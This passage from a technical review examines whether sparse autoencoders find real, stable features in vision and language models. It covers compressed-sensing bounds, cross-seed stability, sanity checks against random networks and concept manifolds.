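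The formula also assumes a sophisticated decoder. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, ask how many dimensions a layer needs if a single weighted sum has to read out each feature, which is roughly how the next layer or an SAE's encoder would do it. When $k$ features are active, each may disturb the reading of another. To keep the total disturbance below $\epsilon$, it is enough that no overlap exceeds $\epsilon/k$, and fitting $n$ such directions into a space takes on the order of

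$$k^2\log n$$

dimensions, times a constant that depends on $\epsilon$. For the same 16,000 features with 20 active, this is about 3,900 instead of 134. Garg and colleagues prove that no arrangement can do much better when $k$ is small enough compared with $n$, and that adding a constant and an activation function hardly helps. Their bound covers every possible combination of active features. If disturbances from unrelated features partly cancel, fewer dimensions may do in practice.

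### Which assumptions real networks meet

The first two steps of the framework don't yet fit together. As Klindt and colleagues acknowledge, the identifiability theorem assumes as many dimensions as latent variables, while superposition means there are fewer dimensions than latent variables. The theorem also assumes dense latent variables on the surface of a sphere, whereas compressed sensing needs sparse ones in ordinary space. Both results could be correct without guaranteeing that a real network meets the assumptions of both. Real training also may not reach the lowest possible loss.

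There is some direct evidence that networks represent features linearly, which matters more than how they come to do so. Klindt and colleagues found that activation vectors add for pictures of an elephant and a pink ball, and the same held for photographs of a dog, a cat and both together. Over ten such examples, the sum of the vectors for the two separate pictures resembled the vector for the combined picture significantly more than a baseline. Adding the pictures' pixels did not produce this effect.

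But simple addition can't represent which features belong together. The sum of "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square" is the same whether the triangle is blue or red. Klindt and colleagues list this as an open problem and also note that variables such as an object's pose may lie on curved surfaces, like the circle of orientations in V1. Templeton and colleagues likewise consider it plausible that networks hold manifolds in superposition.

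Compressed sensing also assumes that the dictionary is known. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) examines when the activation vectors alone determine it. Suppose the vectors are exact sums of at most $K$ atoms whose directions are sufficiently distinct, and the inputs vary richly within every combination of $K$ features. Then no other dictionary of the same size can describe the vectors as sparsely, and any smaller one must sometimes use at least twice as many atoms.

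Peng and colleagues illustrate this with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents one word for the pair. To describe a tree on its own, that person needs a second word that cancels the sidewalk, so the new word saves nothing in the long run. Real text doesn't contain every combination of features, but they also prove a weaker result for dictionaries that are too small and only approximate. Under suitable conditions, these should recover the most common atoms first and keep them as the dictionary grows.

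To test this, they trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 atoms on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 atoms had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their features. For PCA, the shared fraction was mostly zero and never above 15%. Some broad features disappeared at medium sizes and returned in larger SAEs, as the theory predicts.

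This is the best support so far for the assumption that there is a definite set of features to find, although other SAEs have learned different features when only their random initialization changed. The tests used finished embeddings, so the same may not hold in the intermediate layers of models that generate text. The roughly 30% of features without a match in every larger SAE could be artefacts of a small dictionary, as the theory allows, or a sign that part of the representation has no unique sparse description.

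## What tests inside artificial networks show about sparse features

Artificial networks allow experiments that cortex does not. Researchers can record every unit, retrain an SAE from a different starting point, swap the network for a random one, and change an activation to see how the network responds. This lets them directly apply all four tests of a natural unit: whether features describe the activations compactly, whether other runs and methods find the same ones, whether later layers use them, and whether changing them has predictable effects.

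### Missing curve detectors

The artificial case most like V1 is InceptionV1, an image classifier whose early layers researchers had studied unit by unit. One layer contains a family of curve detectors, each tuned to a particular orientation, but some orientations have no detector. Other units respond to curves at two very different orientations, which suggested superposition.

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained SAEs on five early layers and tested the curve-detecting atoms with artificial images of curves. Some atoms closely matched the known curve detectors, and others filled several of the gaps. One SAE also split a double-curve unit into an atom for each curve and a third atom for both. The third atom looked like a mistake, so Gorton trained two more SAEs with a higher penalty on activity. As the penalty rose, the double-curve atom weakened and the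 two single-curve atoms grew stronger.

Gorton presents these results as examples from a very early report. They show that an SAE can find directions that a study of individual units misses. But the orientation of a curve varies continuously around a circle, and an SAE tends to place detectors all the way around that circle, however the network represents it. The new detectors are therefore also consistent with a single continuous representation of curves that the units sample unevenly.

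### Current vision SAEs

A compact description must reconstruct activations accurately from few atoms. Chiaburu and colleagues tested three kinds of sparse autoencoder (SAE) on three vision models (DINOv2, ViT and SigLIP) and three sets of photographs. The SAEs explained 89–99% of the variance in all 27 combinations, but the share of atoms they used varied greatly.

| Kind of SAE | Atoms active | Variance explained | Interpretability score |
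|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | about 50% | 93–99% | 0.15–0.35 |
| TopK (keeps a fixed number of the strongest activations) | about 20% | 90–99% | 0.02–0.16 |
| Matching pursuit (picks atoms one at a time) | 0.8% | 89–99% | 0.28–0.43 |

The matching pursuit SAEs, whose atoms compete as in the V1 model, gave by far the most compact descriptions. The standard SAEs hardly count as a test of sparse features, since half of their atoms were active. For each vision model, the measured overlap among their atoms was identical to four decimal places on all three sets of photographs, so training may have left the atoms close to their random starting point.

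The interpretability score measures whether a language model can describe an atom well enough to predict when it is active. A captioning model describes each square of a 4-by-4 grid laid over the images that activate the atom most. A language model guesses the common concept from some of these captions and uses its guess to predict the atom's activity on other images. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Shuffling the captions reduced it to about zero. In a survey of 16 people, human scores correlated with the language model's at 0.62 over 14 images, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87.

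Even the best scores are moderate, but captions omit visual detail, so a low score may result from that omission rather than a flaw in the atom. The score also did not correlate with another measure of whether an atom represents a single concept. Researchers often treat easily understood atoms as evidence that an SAE has found something real, but which SAEs meet that standard depends on the measure used.

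Matching pursuit also did better on hierarchies of concepts. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) tested SAEs on artificial data in which the directions for broad concepts were at right angles to those for narrow concepts, while directions for concepts at the same level could overlap. Only the matching pursuit SAE preserved both kinds of relation. On a model that processes images and text, it also found features shared by both that SAEs with a one-pass encoder missed.

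### Changing a feature

Experiments that change features provide evidence about whether the network uses them. Templeton and colleagues steered Claude 3 Sonnet with features for landmarks, bias, deception and other concepts, and the outputs changed in ways that matched the features' apparent meanings. But they acknowledge that they have no rigorous way to check whether the features faithfully capture the model's computations.

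Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, removed features from a convolutional network that identified 70 families of aircraft with 92% accuracy. Sharma trained a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 atoms on the network's last feature layer and chose eight atoms that seemed to have clear meanings, such as cockpits, fuselage windows and the struts between a biplane's wings. For images that strongly activated an atom, Sharma set its activation to zero and passed the reconstructed vector to the rest of the network.

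Passing activations through an SAE distorts them even when no atom is changed, so Sharma also measured the effects of reconstruction alone and of removing a random atom. The results suggest that some atoms carry evidence the classifier uses, but this evidence is often spread over many atoms and several parts of the image. The atoms' responses were also less clear-cut than their labels. One atom responded mainly to rear landing gear but sometimes to the engine area, and only on Boeing 737s. Sharma picked the eight atoms for their clarity, so they probably make the dictionary look more interpretable than it is.

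### Random dictionaries and random networks

A successful intervention is stronger evidence for an atom if the same intervention would fail with an arbitrary dictionary. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compares ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions, trained mainly on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model. In one version, the atoms stay fixed at random directions and only the encoder is trained. In another, the encoder's weights stay random and the atoms are trained. In the "soft-frozen" version, both are trained, but each atom must stay within about 37 degrees of its random starting direction.

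| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of the atoms | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from few atoms | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making precise, targeted changes to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row matters most for the fourth test. If a partly random dictionary allows changes as precise as those made with an ordinary SAE, then that precision is not evidence that the SAE's atoms are the right units. A partly random dictionary might allow such precise changes because editing several atoms together can move the activation vector in the right direction even if none of them points that way.

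Defenders of SAEs can reply that the soft-frozen atoms still had room to learn a lot of structure. An atom 37 degrees from its starting direction can have a cosine of 0.6 with something it has learned, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. This argument is weaker for the versions in which the atoms or the encoder could not change at all, which also remained competitive.

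*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also describes a test on artificial data with known features. Each vector had 100 dimensions and combined about 20 of 3,200 features. When all features were equally common, three of four SAE types explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. The fourth type, TopK, found 99.9%, so the features were recoverable. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the features and the other three found 7–9%, almost all of them common features.

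The test is hard because it had only about 100 dimensions, roughly the minimum that the compressed-sensing formula requires for this many features. It still shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well without finding the features that produced them.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* compares SAEs trained on Pythia models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) with SAEs trained on the same models after replacing their weights with random numbers. For larger models, the atoms were about as easy to explain in both cases. When the model received a new random vector for every word, the atoms' explainability scores fell to near chance.

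An SAE can find a feature for a particular word even in a random network, probably because text already has sparse structure. Most words are rare, and the network can preserve their differences well enough for the SAE to tell them apart. An SAE's features may therefore reflect the text more than the network, just as edge detectors may reflect photographs more than the brain.

Training had an effect that these scores did not capture. In trained models, atoms in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, as one would expect of more abstract features, whereas in randomised models they still responded to only one or a few. Interpretability scores alone therefore cannot show that a feature reflects what a network has learned, but comparing layers can help.

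### Dictionaries of different sizes

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, set a standard close to the one used here. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and made of parts that cannot be divided further. To test completeness, they trained eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 atoms each, on one layer of GPT-2 Small. They then moved atoms from larger dictionaries into smaller ones, a method they call stitching.

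If adding an atom improves the smaller SAE's reconstruction, the atom carries new information. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller SAE already covered that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. To avoid testing every combination, Leask and colleagues classified an atom as new if its cosine similarity with every atom in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 atoms in one SAE were new compared with the SAE half its size. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and when it was active, the smaller SAE's error rose by 0.59, compared with 0.29 for the larger one.

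This shows that the smaller dictionary is incomplete, as any small dictionary must be. The atoms that were not new pose a more serious problem, because some resembled several atoms in the smaller SAE, as if the larger one had merged them. Leask and colleagues explain this with an example of three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six atoms, one for each colour and shape, describes a blue square with two active atoms. A dictionary of nine can give each combination its own atom, so it needs only one. The penalty on activity favours the nine-atom dictionary, even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

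Researchers trained a second SAE, a "meta-SAE", on the atoms of a first SAE to see whether those atoms were combinations of simpler elements. The meta-SAE described 49,152 atoms using a dictionary of 2,304 elements, with about four active per atom. The atom for Albert Einstein broke down into elements for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of an atom's elements, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, picked the correct description of the atom from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

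The decomposition explained only 55% of the variance in the atoms' directions. The rest might be noise, or it might be what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. Related concepts often have similar directions, so an atom for Einstein would partly break down into "scientist" and "German" even if the network represented Einstein as a single unit. The meta-SAE therefore shows that many atoms have recognisable parts, but it doesn't show that the network builds the atoms from those parts.

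Dorrell shows that the features an SAE finds depend on dictionary size because of its objective, which has no size at which features stop splitting. Real SAEs met Dorrell's conditions for an optimal dictionary on their training data, but increasingly failed to meet them as the data differed more from it. The best dictionary therefore depends on the text as well as the network.

These results are in some tension with the many features that Peng and colleagues matched across dictionary sizes, but a dictionary can keep some features stable while it splits and merges others. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to choose the dictionary size that suits the task.

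### Dictionaries from different seeds

A stricter test of uniqueness is to train SAEs that differ only in the random seed used to set their starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, ran this test with SAEs of about 131,000 atoms on Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta. Only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. Standard SAEs were more consistent than TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a list of the features a model truly uses.

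In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs of 16,384 atoms each on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each atom reappeared in the other runs. They counted two atoms as the same if their cosine was at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees. Atoms reappeared in about 75% of runs on average, but few were close to this average, since many reappeared in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none.

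The figure is probably higher because the dictionary was smaller and the model was different. Gerasimov and colleagues also used a looser matching rule, which lets several atoms match the same atom, but a strict one-to-one rule gave almost the same matches.

They then measured how much each group matters by removing atoms and passing the altered reconstruction to the rest of GPT-2. Unstable atoms were active less often (0.18% of the time versus 0.44%), so the researchers removed four of them for every stable one. Removing the unstable atoms still had much less effect on the reconstruction and on GPT-2's ability to predict the next word. Automatic explanations mentioned word fragments 39% of the time for unstable atoms and 11% for stable ones, which more often responded to phrases and broader meanings.

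The SAE features that every run finds are also the ones that affect later layers most, so a stable core of features passes two of the four tests. This is the best evidence against the claim that SAE features are arbitrary. But it comes from a small, old model, and SAEs for large models usually have far bigger dictionaries.

Another reply is to make the SAE itself more consistent. Gerasimov and colleagues describe several such methods, including Archetypal SAEs, which tie each atom to typical examples in the data. They also pooled atoms from many runs, removed duplicates and initialized a new SAE with the most reproducible ones. After brief training, the new SAE reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one.

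Consistency from anchoring the atoms is useful, but it is weaker evidence than agreement between independent runs. A researcher could make any SAE repeatable by always using the same seed. If several dictionaries describe the activations equally well, anchoring picks one of them without showing that it reflects the network's structure better than the others.

Individual unstable atoms changed from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of activation space each time, so they are not pure noise. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that different runs of the SAE produce different axes for the same region. But the region is large, with an effective dimension of about 450 to 500, or roughly 60% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions. Its reproducibility is consistent with many small curved structures but does not show that any exist.

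### Capturing and tiling a manifold

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, propose a more specific explanation for why dictionaries differ. If a concept lies on a curved surface, many sets of atoms can cover it equally well, as with the circle of orientations in V1. Bhalla and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences that differed in one detail, such as the age in "They are 30 years old". In layer 19, the days of the week formed a circle, years a helix and temperatures a line. Colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it.

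They also tested whether these shapes affect behaviour by moving an activation in small steps from the average for one value to the average for the next, for example from Wednesday to Thursday. The probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly, so position on the manifold passes the fourth test for these concepts. The experiment alone does not show that changing a few well-chosen atoms would work worse.

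Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two ways an SAE can represent a manifold. In **capture**, one small group of atoms describes every point on the manifold, using no more atoms than the smallest flat space that contains it has dimensions. In **tiling**, different atoms cover different parts. The manifold is called shattered if the parts hardly overlap, and diluted if many redundant atoms are active at each point and no small group is enough.

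| | Days of the week on a circle |
|---|---|
| Capture | The same two atoms describe every day, in different proportions |
| Shattering | Each day has its own atoms |
| Dilution | Each day activates many atoms, most of which also respond to other days |

They prove that capture is possible under certain conditions. Suppose a manifold fills $k$ flat dimensions, the dictionary contains $k$ atoms that span them, and the SAE reconstructs the manifold well. Let $\mu$ be the largest overlap between any two atoms, measured by the size of their cosine. Then an idealised decoder captures the manifold if

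$$\mu<\frac{1}{2k-1}$$

This number comes from comparing a point's overlap with right and wrong atoms. Let the point be a sum of the $k$ right atoms, and let $c$ be the size of the largest coefficient. The point's overlap with the atom that has this coefficient is at least $c-(k-1)\mu c$, because each of the other $k-1$ right atoms can reduce it by at most $\mu c$. Its overlap with a wrong atom is at most $k\mu c$. A decoder that picks the best match therefore chooses a right atom if $1-(k-1)\mu>k\mu$, which rearranges to the condition above.

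For a circle, $k=2$ and the overlap must be below 1/3, so every pair of atoms in the dictionary must be at least 70 degrees apart. For a manifold in three dimensions, the limit is 1/5. A dictionary with separate but similar atoms for neighbouring values does not meet this condition.

The theorem also allows negative coefficients, which a standard SAE does not. With non-negative activations, two atoms can reach only a wedge of the plane, so a circle around the origin needs at least three. Three evenly spaced atoms have pairwise cosines of −½, which is more overlap than the theorem allows. A standard SAE may therefore be unable to capture some of the simplest manifolds in the way the theorem describes.

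### Tests on artificial manifolds and Llama

Bhalla and colleagues first tested the theory on 48 artificial manifolds, six each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls (rolled-up sheets), helices, flat disks and line segments. Each data point was a sum of points from four manifolds in a 128-dimensional space. They trained SAEs with 512 atoms, allowing between 3 and 25 to be active at once. To score how well an SAE captured a manifold, they kept only a few atoms whose directions best matched it and measured how accurately those atoms rebuilt the manifold's contribution to the data.

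The SAE captured the manifolds best when about four atoms could be active. With fewer, it split them across unrelated groups of atoms, and with many more it diluted them. Four is fewer than the theory suggests, because the manifolds fill 2.6 dimensions on average and capturing four of them at once should take about ten atoms. The test also involves little crowding, since the manifolds together need about 126 dimensions, slightly fewer than the space has. A language model may have to fit in far more.

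Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE (standard, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka) on Llama, with about 33,000 or 66,000 atoms. On average across types and manifolds, using more atoms to reconstruct a manifold kept improving the reconstruction well after the number used exceeded the manifold's flat dimensions. This is dilution, in which SAEs preserve the geometry but spread it over too many atoms.

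Individual atoms had tuning curves like those of V1 neurons. Each responded most to part of a manifold and less to neighbouring values, and several atoms overlapped at each point. On the manifold of years, some atoms responded to every tenth year and others indicated the decade. This example is weaker evidence against sparse features than it may seem, because an atom for years ending in 7 represents a digit, which is arguably a feature in its own right and not a fragment of a curve.

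Bhalla and colleagues also compared the different SAEs. The atoms' directions and their activity on random text matched poorly across SAEs, but their activity on the points of a particular manifold matched well. This suggests that the manifold is more reproducible than the atoms that cover it. Some agreement was inevitable, though, because all the SAEs reconstructed the same activations, and an accurate reconstruction has to preserve their arrangement.

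Manifolds also explain only part of the disagreement between seeds. If they were the main cause, unstable atoms should mostly represent things like dates, ages and colours. Gerasimov and colleagues cite this explanation, but they found that many unstable atoms respond to punctuation or fragments of words.

### Finding manifolds from the atoms

If an SAE scatters a manifold across many atoms, researchers have to work out which atoms belong together. Bhalla and colleagues do this with an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Let $s_i$ be 1 if atom $i$ is active and −1 if it is not. The model assigns each pattern of activity a probability

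$$p(s)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j+\sum_i h_is_i\Big)$$

The numbers $h_i$ account for how often each atom is active on its own. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures how strongly two atoms tend to be active together, or to be active separately, once the model has accounted for all the others. If two atoms are active together only because both accompany a third, their coupling should be close to zero even though their activity is correlated.

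Atoms that capture a manifold are active together and have positive couplings, while atoms that shatter it exclude one another and have negative couplings. For example, atoms for Monday and Thursday exclude one another because a day cannot be both. Dilution produces a mixture of positive and negative couplings. The method therefore looks for groups with strong couplings of either sign.

Bhalla and colleagues compared this method with others using the three most relevant atoms for each of three manifolds (colours, days and temperature). Ising couplings and a simpler measure of how often atoms are active together separated the groups most clearly. The similarity of the atoms' directions separated them less clearly, since atoms for distant parts of a manifold can point in quite different directions. In a full dictionary, the Ising method recovered temperature, colour and political bias as separate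 groups. It also found a manifold nobody had looked for, which represents how uncertain a scientific measurement is.

The comparison used only nine atoms, so it gives little evidence of how reliable the method is across tens of thousands. Atoms that respond to several unrelated concepts also make the groups less distinct. Bhalla and colleagues call the approach a workaround until someone develops a tool that looks for manifolds directly.

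### Sums of manifolds

Bhalla and colleagues describe an activation vector as an additive mixture of manifolds:

$$x=\sum_{i\in S}f_i(m_i)$$

$S$ is the small set of manifolds active for a given input, $m_i$ is a position on manifold $i$, and $f_i$ turns that position into a vector. If a manifold is a ray from the origin, its contribution is a fixed direction multiplied by a strength, like an atom multiplied by its activation. When every manifold is a ray, the equation becomes the one an SAE assumes.

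The V1 recordings also fit this mixed description, in which few elements are active at a time but each can have a shape. For example, a concept such as Einstein could be close to a ray, while the day of the week is a circle.

A further result supports the additive part. Some dictionaries consist of typical examples, called landmarks, instead of directions, and rebuild a vector as a weighted average of them. Bhalla and colleagues prove that landmarks cannot approximate the separate manifolds in a sum, because each landmark represents a whole combination, such as one day together with one colour. Directions avoid this problem because the directions for a colour can contribute the same amount whatever the day.

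But the equation reconciles the two sides partly because it is very flexible. Two circles in separate planes that always occur together form a torus, and the equation can describe them as two manifolds or as one. The same difficulty arises with a dictionary that can describe a blue square with one atom or two. Bhalla and colleagues do not claim that real networks satisfy the equation, and they call the word "manifold" "partly convention" and "partly hope".

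The evidence for manifolds is also more selective than the evidence for atoms. Most of the known examples come from researchers who chose a continuous concept and wrote sentences to vary it, whereas an SAE learns its atoms from ordinary text without a concept chosen in advance. A fair comparison would use a method that learns manifolds directly from ordinary text and train it with many seeds. It would then test whether the method finds the same manifolds each time, and whether changing them affects the model more predictably than changing atoms does.
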